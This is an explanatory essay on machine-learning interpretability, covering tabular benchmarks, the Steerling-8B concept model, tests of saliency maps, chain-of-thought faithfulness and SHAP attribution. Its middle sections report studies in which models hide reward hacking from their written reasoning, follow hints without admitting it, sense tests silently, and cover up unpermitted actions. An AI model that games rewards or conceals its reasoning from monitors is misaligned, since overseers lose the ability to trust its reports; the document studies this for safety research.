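The most careful recent comparison is *TabArena* (2025), in which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept only 51. They rejected the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or not being a real prediction task. They ranked models by Elo, the chess rating system. A model wins on a dataset if it predicts better than its opponent, and a 400-point lead means it should win about 91 percent of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

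In 2025 the EBM had a rating of 1,292 and LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, had a rating of 1,532, so LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80 percent of datasets. Both ratings are for versions that had been tuned and then *ensembled*, which means averaging several differently tuned copies.

By autumn 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 99 entries, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists them all. For each model, the last column below gives the percentage by which the best entry's error on each dataset was lower than the model's, averaged across datasets.

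| Model | Elo with default settings | Elo after tuning and ensembling | Best entry's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | not listed | 4.4% |

(The percentages are for the tuned and ensembled versions, except for Kumo-Tabular.)

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are about equal. Tuning helps LightGBM much more, and it should then beat the EBM about 71 percent of the time. But Elo depends only on which model wins, not by how much, and the last column shows that their errors are not very different in size.

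Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, as are all of the top ten models. Each is a large neural network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender can give the network a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, and it will predict the outcomes for new applicants without further training. The ratings imply that Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets. Rudin wrote before these models existed, and they are the best evidence so far that black boxes can have a real advantage on tabular data. A regulator would probably not accept that two models perform at "the same level" when one has a fifth less error.

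However, results vary widely across the 51 datasets behind that average. Erickson and colleagues publish scores for each one. On a dataset about which borrowers will get into financial trouble, the tuned and ensembled EBM had an AUC of 0.865, and the best models had 0.867. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who got into trouble and one who didn't, the best models would rank two more pairs correctly than the EBM. TabICL, a foundation model from that year, scored 0.866, and a linear model scored 0.841.

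The results were very different for predicting the noise made by an aircraft wing section, where the EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels. The error was 1.33 for CatBoost, a third program for boosted trees, and 1.07 for the foundation model TabPFNv2. The EBM also did clearly worse on a drug-discovery dataset. On datasets about people, such as those used to predict who will respond to a bank's marketing or leave for another job, its AUC was usually within about 0.01 of the best.

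A likely reason is that wing noise is measured precisely and follows physical laws in which several features act together. An additive model with pairwise terms can't fully represent those joint effects. Whether someone repays a loan depends on things like illness and divorce that are not in the credit file, so a more complicated model can add little accuracy. This fits the Rashomon argument, since many models predict noisy outcomes about equally well. It also supports Rudin's case, since her main concern is decisions about people. But Erickson and colleagues' figures are from 2025, and newer foundation models may now predict better than interpretable models on credit data too.

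Simpler interpretable models are a riskier choice. *XNNTab* (2025) compared several models on seven datasets, using a version of the F1 score that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.638, a decision tree 0.448, and logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, 0.224. A neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable scored 0.634. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.015 below XGBoost. A company can make its black box look necessary by comparing it with logistic regression on a dataset like the first.

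*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* offers some help in choosing an interpretable model for a fairer comparison with a black box. It tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no predictions, most of the methods overlapped in performance, and the best one depended heavily on the dataset. The methods that try hardest to keep models small also took much longer to train. A lender would do well to try several methods, and may find that the most readable model predicts as well as the others.

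All these benchmarks use fixed datasets, and Rudin thinks they therefore miss the main advantage of interpretable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse. This is one team's experience, and people can improve the data for a black box too. But Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the features could change their ranking of models.

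Researchers are also trying to make the foundation models themselves interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that reads a table and outputs the curves of an additive model. The paper's own method explicitly links each prediction to past examples, so a lender could look up the earlier borrowers behind a decision.

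### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Rudin's claim was mainly about data in tables, but Rudin also gives an example from images. The bird-recognition network that compares parts of photographs was about as accurate as the black-box networks it was based on. Language is harder, because there is no obvious limit to what a text can be about.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). The model extends an older design, the *concept bottleneck*, in which a network first estimates how strongly each named concept on a list is present in the input, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For a bird, the concepts might be "red throat" and "long beak".

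An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and uses that list to give every possible next word a score. Steerling-8B has an extra layer between those two steps. The layer splits the list of numbers into parts that add up to the whole: one part for each named concept, plus parts that have no name. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, each word's score splits up in the same way:

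score of a word = contributions of named concepts + contribution of the unnamed remainder

To use invented numbers, the word "payments" might score 4.6, with 3.1 from a concept like "consumer debt", 0.8 from "banking" and 0.7 from the remainder. These parts add up exactly to the score. Someone can also turn a concept up or down and see how the text changes.

Madsen and colleagues built a system that tagged millions of documents and merged hundreds of millions of tags into just over 33,000 concepts. The system then labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They kept the unnamed remainder because no fixed list of concepts can cover everything in a text.

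Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more computing power to train them, and researchers fit curves called *scaling laws* to this improvement. Adding the concept layer shifted the fitted curves by a small, fixed amount. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not reduce performance more as models get larger. The layer accounts for 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they calculate that it would account for under 1 percent in the largest models.

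Steerling-8B also came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The shortfall could come from the concepts, the smaller amount of computing power or both. The comparison with and without the concept layer is better evidence because it changes only one thing. But it covers only models far smaller than today's best, and the loss in performance, though constant across those sizes, might not stay constant in larger models.

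### Is Steerling-8B interpretable in Rudin's sense?

The best argument that Steerling-8B is interpretable comes from Rudin's own example, the bird network. Both models compute their answers from what they display. The length of Steerling-8B's concept list needn't make it uninterpretable, because a reader could look at only the few concepts that contributed most to a word, just as a refused applicant needs to see only the rule that applied.

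Steerling-8B's reasoning is harder to check than the rule list, however. An applicant can check whether a rule applies by looking at the credit file. Nobody can check why Steerling-8B rated "consumer debt" as strongly present, because the rest of the network, which has 96 percent of the parameters, computes that rating in a way nobody can follow. The bird network has the same weakness, but its user can at least look at the two throats and see whether they are alike. A concept's name is weaker evidence because it comes from an automatic labelling system, and the network may have learned something slightly different from what the name suggests.

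The unnamed remainder is another problem, and it is more serious the larger the remainder is. If it supplies 5 percent of a typical score, the named concepts account for most of the score, but if it supplies half, the reader doesn't know what half of the score means, even though the sum is still exact. Madsen and colleagues report that the named concepts account for a larger share of the predictions in larger models. This is encouraging, since one might expect a more capable model to rely on more things that have no name.

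Steerling-8B is therefore not an interpretable model as defined here, because a person can follow only its last step. On Rudin's looser spectrum it belongs near the lightly constrained end, far from the three-rule list. The scaling results suggest that a language model can be partly constrained with little loss in predictive performance, but they don't show that a language model would predict well if people could follow every step. If a lender used Steerling-8B to write its refusal letters, the lender could see that "consumer debt" had raised the score of a word, but not how the network had found consumer debt in the applicant's file.

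## Tests of whether explanations report what drove the output

A lender that uses SHAP to explain its model of several hundred trees can't check the explanations against the true reasons, because nobody knows them. Researchers instead make a change whose effect they already know and check whether the explanation changes to match. They might scramble the model, train it on doctored data or add a clue to a question, none of which requires human subjects.

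Suppose a researcher alters a copy of the lender's model so that it ignores debt. The table's entry for debt, which was "plus 9", should now be zero. If it is still 9, the table doesn't describe the model. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it, since a method might respond properly to this change and miss others.

### Scrambling the network

The best-known tests of this kind come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo (who later worked on Steerling-8B) and colleagues. The team took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a map of what it relied on to recognise a bird should have changed drastically.

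Some maps changed, including the plain gradient maps that Simonyan and colleagues introduced. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps after the team scrambled the upper layers, which matter most for distinguishing one label from another.

In a second test, the team trained networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training set but did no better than guessing on new images, since the labels had no relation to the images. Some methods still gave maps much like those for a network trained on the correct labels.

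Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The two looked alike, which fits Rudin's point that such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label.

### A clue that some networks use and others don't

A scrambled network is an extreme case, and in practice an engineer wants to know whether a working network relies on something it shouldn't, such as the snow behind the wolves. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built a test for this from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

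Clark and colleagues made three versions of the data and trained 25 networks on each. In the first, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

They then checked that the first group had learned to use the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on new photographs with the same pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the second group scored 0.89 on both. So the researchers knew, without using any explanation method, which networks depended on the watermark to tell the animals apart.

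Next they applied five attribution methods to each test photograph with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance the methods assigned to that patch compared with the whole image. If the methods showed what the networks had learned, the patch should have scored much higher for the first group. It scored about the same for all three groups, including networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark had been a clue during training accounted for at most 3 percent.

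The maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. They also gave the watermark much less importance when the researchers recoded the images to give bright pixels small values instead of large ones. This makes sense for methods that multiply a network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's value, because a large value produces a large score whatever the network has learned.

Highlighting the watermark may not always have been an error. A network trained on the balanced photographs may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it and classify the animal underneath, in which case a faithful explanation should give those pixels some weight. Watermarks had some effect even on the networks trained without them, which did slightly worse when half the test images had one. Clark and colleagues also discarded the plus and minus signs of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark counted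 towards "dog" in one group and not in the others.

These points explain why the patch might get some importance even in networks without the fault, but they don't justify how people use the maps. Someone debugging a network looks for bright patches, and here a bright patch barely helped identify the networks with the fault.

That casts doubt on a well-known success. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output score back through its layers to the pixels, on a network that sorted horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one group, and they concluded that the method had exposed the network's reliance on it. Clark and colleagues used the same settings on networks that had not learned to rely on the watermark, and the maps still highlighted it. The 2019 diagnosis may well be right, but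 the map alone couldn't establish it. An engineer would still have to remove the watermark and rerun the network, as with the snow.

### When methods disagree

Another check is to run several methods on one prediction and compare the explanations. Krishna and colleagues did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). According to Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the comparison covered six methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

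The second lender's table can show what such a figure means. SHAP ranks the applicant's features by size of contribution: recent late payment, share of accounts with late payments, debt, and length of credit history. Suppose another method puts debt first and keeps the other three in the same order. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.4. The first list would lead the applicant to think the main problem was a recent late payment, and the second that it was debt.

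Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can make different comparisons. For example, a simple model might add 1.5 points of risk for each £1,000 of debt and 3 points for each late payment, and be used to score an applicant who owes £10,000 and has paid late four times.

| Compared with | Points for debt | Points for late payments |
|---|---|---|
| The average applicant, who owes £4,000 and has paid late twice | 9 | 6 |
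| The average approved borrower, who owes £8,000 and has never paid late | 3 | 12 |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. Debt matters more in one and late payments in the other, although the model and the applicant are the same.

The comparison point is one of five choices that Sarpong and Commey identify. Another is what it means for a feature to be absent. A program usually can't delete someone's debt from the file, so it has to fill in a value, and different values give different scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore think it is usually wrong to ask which explanation is correct, and they cite an impossibility theorem that shows some disagreement is unavoidable. They want researchers to publish these choices along with the scores.

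This defence works well for the mathematics but less well for the letter to the applicant, which gives one set of reasons and rarely mentions what the lender compared the applicant with. A lender that wanted to play down a feature could choose a comparison that makes it look small. Sarpong and Commey also note that people can tamper with a model to produce almost any attributions they like while hardly changing its predictions.

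Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they show what drove the output. Two methods that both respond to sharp edges will agree about a watermark, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers ranking the methods by faithfulness have reached incompatible conclusions on the same benchmarks, which suggests that the tests depend on similar choices.

### Models that write out their own reasons

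A language model can produce an explanation without a separate tool. Most advanced models now generate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so the reasoning may help produce the answer, which a SHAP table cannot do. But it may also omit factors that affected the answer. Madsen and colleagues warn that the stated reason can sound sensible yet have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

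Researchers check for omissions with a hint test:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint added that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

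The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. The third step matters most, because an explanation can accurately leave out a hint that didn't affect the answer. The two questions differ only in the hint, so a switch is good evidence that the hint caused the new answer.

A switch to the hinted option isn't perfect evidence that the hint caused it, since a model may change its answer at random. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by counting switches to unhinted options. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and switches to the hinted option 200 times and to the two remaining options 20 times in total. That is 10 random switches per option, so about 10 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably random too.

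An early version of the test appeared in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. To give one subtle hint, the researchers began the prompt with a few solved examples and rearranged the options so that the right answer was always A. On 13 sets of reasoning problems, hints like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

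The models produced other reasons instead. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". The model correctly connected the phrase with football without the hint, but when the hint was added it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport and answered that the sentence was implausible. A reader would see a mistake about sport, with no sign that the order of the options had caused it.

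Those models had little or no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's formatting code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, but the hints were different and some were much easier to notice.

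Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 percent of questions, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time, so reading it would rarely have revealed the cheating.

Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without working anything out, so it can give the same answer whether or not its reasoning mentions the hint. But if a model can't do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate steps, the text has to contain some of the work that produced the answer, and a reader has a better chance of seeing where the model went wrong.

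That safeguard weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings suggest that the newest models' written reasoning is less informative, but neither comes from a hint test, so they can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 25 percent.

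Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any other current model, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A clean-looking chain of thought from such a model is weaker evidence of what drove the output, though the ability doesn't show that the model uses it to hide anything.

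### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If a model writes that it is going to cheat, an obvious response is to penalise it for writing that. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for *reward hacking* also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

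Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, found that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cases in which the model used a hack without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent of all cases where it used one at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

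The first number would have been misleading by itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model hacked 100 times in a period early in training, about 11 of them silently. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, the model would have hacked 126 times in a similar period at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

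Training strengthens whatever leads to a higher score. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it, and the second option also keeps the shortcut's reward. This doesn't require the model to plan to deceive anyone.

In a similar Google run, where the system that assigned penalties no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the drop was probably caused by the penalty on the reasoning and not by something else about training. The run was small and didn't produce any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa still treat it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

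The same problem could arise with any explanation trained or selected to look acceptable. If a lender rewarded its software for writing refusal letters that drew no complaints, the letters might become more soothing while the lending decisions stayed the same.

### Changing the inside of a model

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model's behaviour from outside. Researchers with access to a network can also examine its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A common tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a fact from those numbers, such as whether an applicant is in debt.

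A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but as Madsen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the network uses it. The applicant's debt might be easy to read from the activations yet play no part in the decision.

A researcher has to intervene to find out what drove the output. Suppose a network refuses an applicant with high debts and approves an otherwise identical one with low debts. The researcher reruns the network on the first file and, partway through, replaces the numbers thought to represent debt with those from the second file. If the refusal turns into an approval, those numbers contributed to the refusal. If nothing changes, either the network doesn't use them for this decision or it has the same information somewhere else.

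This is causal evidence about the model, because the researcher changed one thing and observed the effect. The experiment shows that the network's representation of debt affects its decision, but it doesn't establish whether debt makes borrowers default.

Interventions can mislead too. If turning a concept up strongly changes the output, the concept *can* affect the output, but it may not have done so in the original case. Removing the concept is a better test of that, but may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Deleting parts of the input has the same drawback, since most networks aren't trained on inputs with missing words. Madsen and colleagues addressed this in Steerling-8B by training the model to fill in blanked-out words.

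### How reliable the newer tools are

Anthropic has tried turning activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model being studied. One is trained to describe a list of activations in words, and the other to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

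The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A reader of the chain of thought can't detect that kind of omission. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

The descriptions are still explanations from another model, so they need the same testing as other explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. A sentence could help rebuild the numbers and still contain something false. Even a true sentence, like a probe's result, might describe information that the model never acts on. The researchers therefore checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

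Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to explain fully how networks work, by splitting them into understandable parts and tracing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey said that the team had moved over the past year towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had already made by December 2025.

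Part of the reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the model at the time. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving more practical than the full account, and Anthropic now uses such tools in some of the monitors it runs on live systems. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

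## What an attribution number says about causes

Suppose the second lender's table is faithful, so that "plus 9" for debt correctly describes the model. The refused applicant still can't tell directly from that number whether paying off some debt would improve the score or the ability to repay. The number's meaning depends on how SHAP handles features whose values it treats as unknown.

### The Shapley formula

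SHAP's shares follow an exact formula. Let n be the number of features, S any group of them, and v(S) the output one would expect from the model on knowing only the values in S. To get the share of feature i, SHAP takes every group S that doesn't include i and adds up

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are only two orderings, so each feature's share is the plain average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

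The formula doesn't define v(S), which depends on how SHAP fills in the missing values. There are two main ways to do it:

- *Marginal* attribution draws the missing values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. If the known age is 19, the program may fill in a credit history of 30 years.
- *Conditional* attribution draws them from people who share the known values, so a 19-year-old gets a short credit history.

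Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and features in a credit file rarely are.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. A lender wants to estimate how much trouble its customers have paying their bills (Y) from their debt (X1) and their number of credit cards (X2). The features follow a normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The trained model is f = 2·X1, so it does not use the number of cards. For a customer one unit above average on both features, the model's output is 2, compared with an average output of 0.

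| What the program knows | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Debt only | 2 | 2 |
| Cards only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Only the "cards only" row differs. Customers with this many cards have an average debt of 0.8, so the conditional method expects an output of 1.6. The marginal method ignores this connection and expects 0. The shares are then:

- marginal: debt gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2, and cards get ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0;
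- conditional: debt gets ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2, and cards get ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8.

Both pairs add up to 2, the gap between this customer's prediction and the average.

### Three causal stories behind the same numbers

Suppose the lender wants to help customers who struggle with their bills, and considers clearing some of their debt or cancelling some of their cards. Whether either would work depends on what causes each of the three variables. Here are three possibilities.

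| | How the variables arise | Effect of debt on trouble | Effect of cards on trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first (X2 ← X1 → Y) | X2 = 0.8·X1 + noise; Y = 2·X1 + noise | 2 | 0 |
| Cards first (X2 → X1 → Y) | X1 = 0.8·X2 + noise; Y = 2·X1 + noise | 2 | 1.6 |
| Trouble first (Y → X1 → X2) | X1 = 0.4·Y + noise; X2 = 0.8·X1 + noise | 0 | 0 |

(The noise terms are independent and normal, with sizes that give both features a variance of 1 and Y a variance of 5. An effect is the average change in Y if someone raised the feature by one unit.)

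If debt comes first, people in debt open more cards and also struggle with their bills, so cancelling cards would do nothing. If cards come first, having more cards leads people to borrow more, and cancelling some would help. If trouble comes first, people borrow because they can't pay their bills, and neither policy would reduce the trouble.

All three stories produce the same joint distribution of debt, cards and trouble, so the lender's data would look the same and training would produce the same model. Any attribution method that works only from the model and the data must therefore give the same output in all three cases. More records of the same kind wouldn't help the lender tell the stories apart. The lender would need outside information, such as an experiment or knowledge of which came first.

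The marginal shares of 2 and 0 happen to equal the true effects if debt comes first. If cards come first, the true effects add up to 3.6, so no method whose shares must add up to the prediction, here 2, could give them.

In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) conclude that a variable's Shapley value does not reflect its causal relationship with the outcome. They also show that removing a variable with a high Shapley value need not make predictions worse. The cards are an example, since they get a conditional share of 0.8 although the best model doesn't use them.

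### Causes of the model's output

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal expectations, and other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that those attempts were a mistake because the marginal expectations were the right ones to use.

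Janzing and colleagues distinguish a customer's real debt from the debt figure entered into the program. Having more cards may lead a person to borrow more, but changing the number in the "cards" field doesn't change the number in the "debt" field. So if someone sets one input to a new value, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, and the expected output is exactly the marginal v(S). Marginal attribution therefore measures the causes of the program's output. The calculation needs no causal knowledge about borrowers, so it can't provide any, and Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that they are not talking about causal relations outside the computer.

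The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, as it did with the cards. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this with real health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. Body mass index wasn't an input, but conditional attribution gave it some of the credit because it correlates with features the model did use. So conditional SHAP, unlike marginal SHAP, is open to Rudin's complaint about explanations that mention race when the model doesn't use it.

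Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's inventors, also compared the two versions on loans. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they set up to ten features to the population average, one after another in rank order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is good evidence for marginal attribution if a refused applicant wants a better score from the same model. But the test measured only the model's predictions, and changing the inputs did not change anyone's ability to repay.

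### The case for conditional attribution

Mixing values from different people is also the marginal method's main weakness. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that the method runs the model on inputs that could never occur, like the 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Training doesn't ensure sensible outputs for such inputs, yet those outputs affect the explanation.

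They tested this on artificial data with 20 features, where an outlier was a case whose first five features broke a pattern that the other cases followed. Their model identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest shares. Marginal explanations failed about a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

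Another objection is that models with the same predictions can get different marginal explanations. Suppose debt and cards were always equal. The models 2·X1, 2·X2 and X1 + X2 would then make the same predictions for all real customers, but the example customer's marginal shares would be 2 and 0 under the first model, 0 and 2 under the second, and 1 and 1 under the third. The conditional shares would be 1 and 1 under all three.

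A lender could exploit this to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict who earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction in 98.5 percent of cases, so any bias against women must have largely survived. But the marginal share for sex, averaged over many people, fell to zero. The conditional attributions were much the same for both versions.

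Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics try to combine the advantages of marginal and conditional attribution in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). Their method runs the model only on realistic inputs, but relies less than conditional attribution on correlations in the data. Two of the three also co-wrote the 2019 defence of marginal attribution, so they evidently took the objection about impossible inputs seriously.

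Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional attribution should depend on the purpose. A refused applicant needs to know about the model, so marginal attribution suits them better. A scientist may care more about patterns in the data than about the model. To illustrate this, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a linear model of a kind that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional attribution found more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model didn't use but that were correlated with ones it did.

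The researchers designed the simulation so that the drug response couldn't affect the genes, and they included no hidden common cause. The result therefore isn't evidence that conditional attribution finds causes. In real patients, the same ranking could include genes whose activity the disease had changed.

### What a reader can infer about the model

The "plus 9" concerns only the model. Even within the model, it doesn't imply that a slightly lower debt figure would improve the applicant's score, according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

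Suppose the model uses only debt. The SHAP value for debt is then the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. The applicant owes £10,000 and has a predicted risk of 55 percent, and the average is 46 percent, so the table shows "plus 9". A different model could also predict 55 percent at £10,000, but have predicted risk *fall* as debt rises from £9,000 to £11,000. If its predictions for much larger or smaller debts kept the average at 46 percent, the table would still show "plus 9", but the applicant would lower their predicted risk by owing slightly more. Predicted risk could also be flat around £10,000, so that a small change in debt would not change it.

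The general theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means the shares add up to the prediction minus the average. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

Suppose a reader uses the attribution to decide whether the model's risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's position. Under the theorem, the reader's worst-case chance of recognising a rising curve and worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin instead gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches that limit.

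The theorem needs two conditions. Some people in the comparison data must have debts outside the range the applicant is asking about, which is nearly always true. The model must also come from a family flexible enough that its behavior near the applicant can vary independently of its behavior far away. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible, but linear models aren't, and SHAP does give the right direction for them. This explains how marginal attribution could work so well in Chen and colleagues' loan test, which used a logistic regression. The theorem is about what a reader can learn from any one attribution method, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that the methods must disagree.

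Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested typical cases. For a simple family of one-feature curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature changed slightly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in accuracy in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

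A share of zero can also mislead. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will do. For honours students it always predicts 1. For other students it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from a city, 4 if they study arts and come from elsewhere, and 0 otherwise. For an honours student from a city who studies science, only honours status matters to the prediction, since the student could change subject and move house without affecting it. But if all types of student are equally common, the formula gives honours status a share of exactly 0, the city 0.08 and science −0.5.

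Honours status gets zero because it raises the prediction compared with other science students and lowers it compared with arts students, and these differences cancel out. Because the features here are independent, switching between marginal and conditional attribution wouldn't change the result. One could defend the zero as a correct measure of how this student differs from the average student, but few readers would guess that it measures this.

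Mistakes of this kind can affect serious decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that some of the eligibility rules had no effect on the survival result. Values near zero don't generally justify that conclusion.

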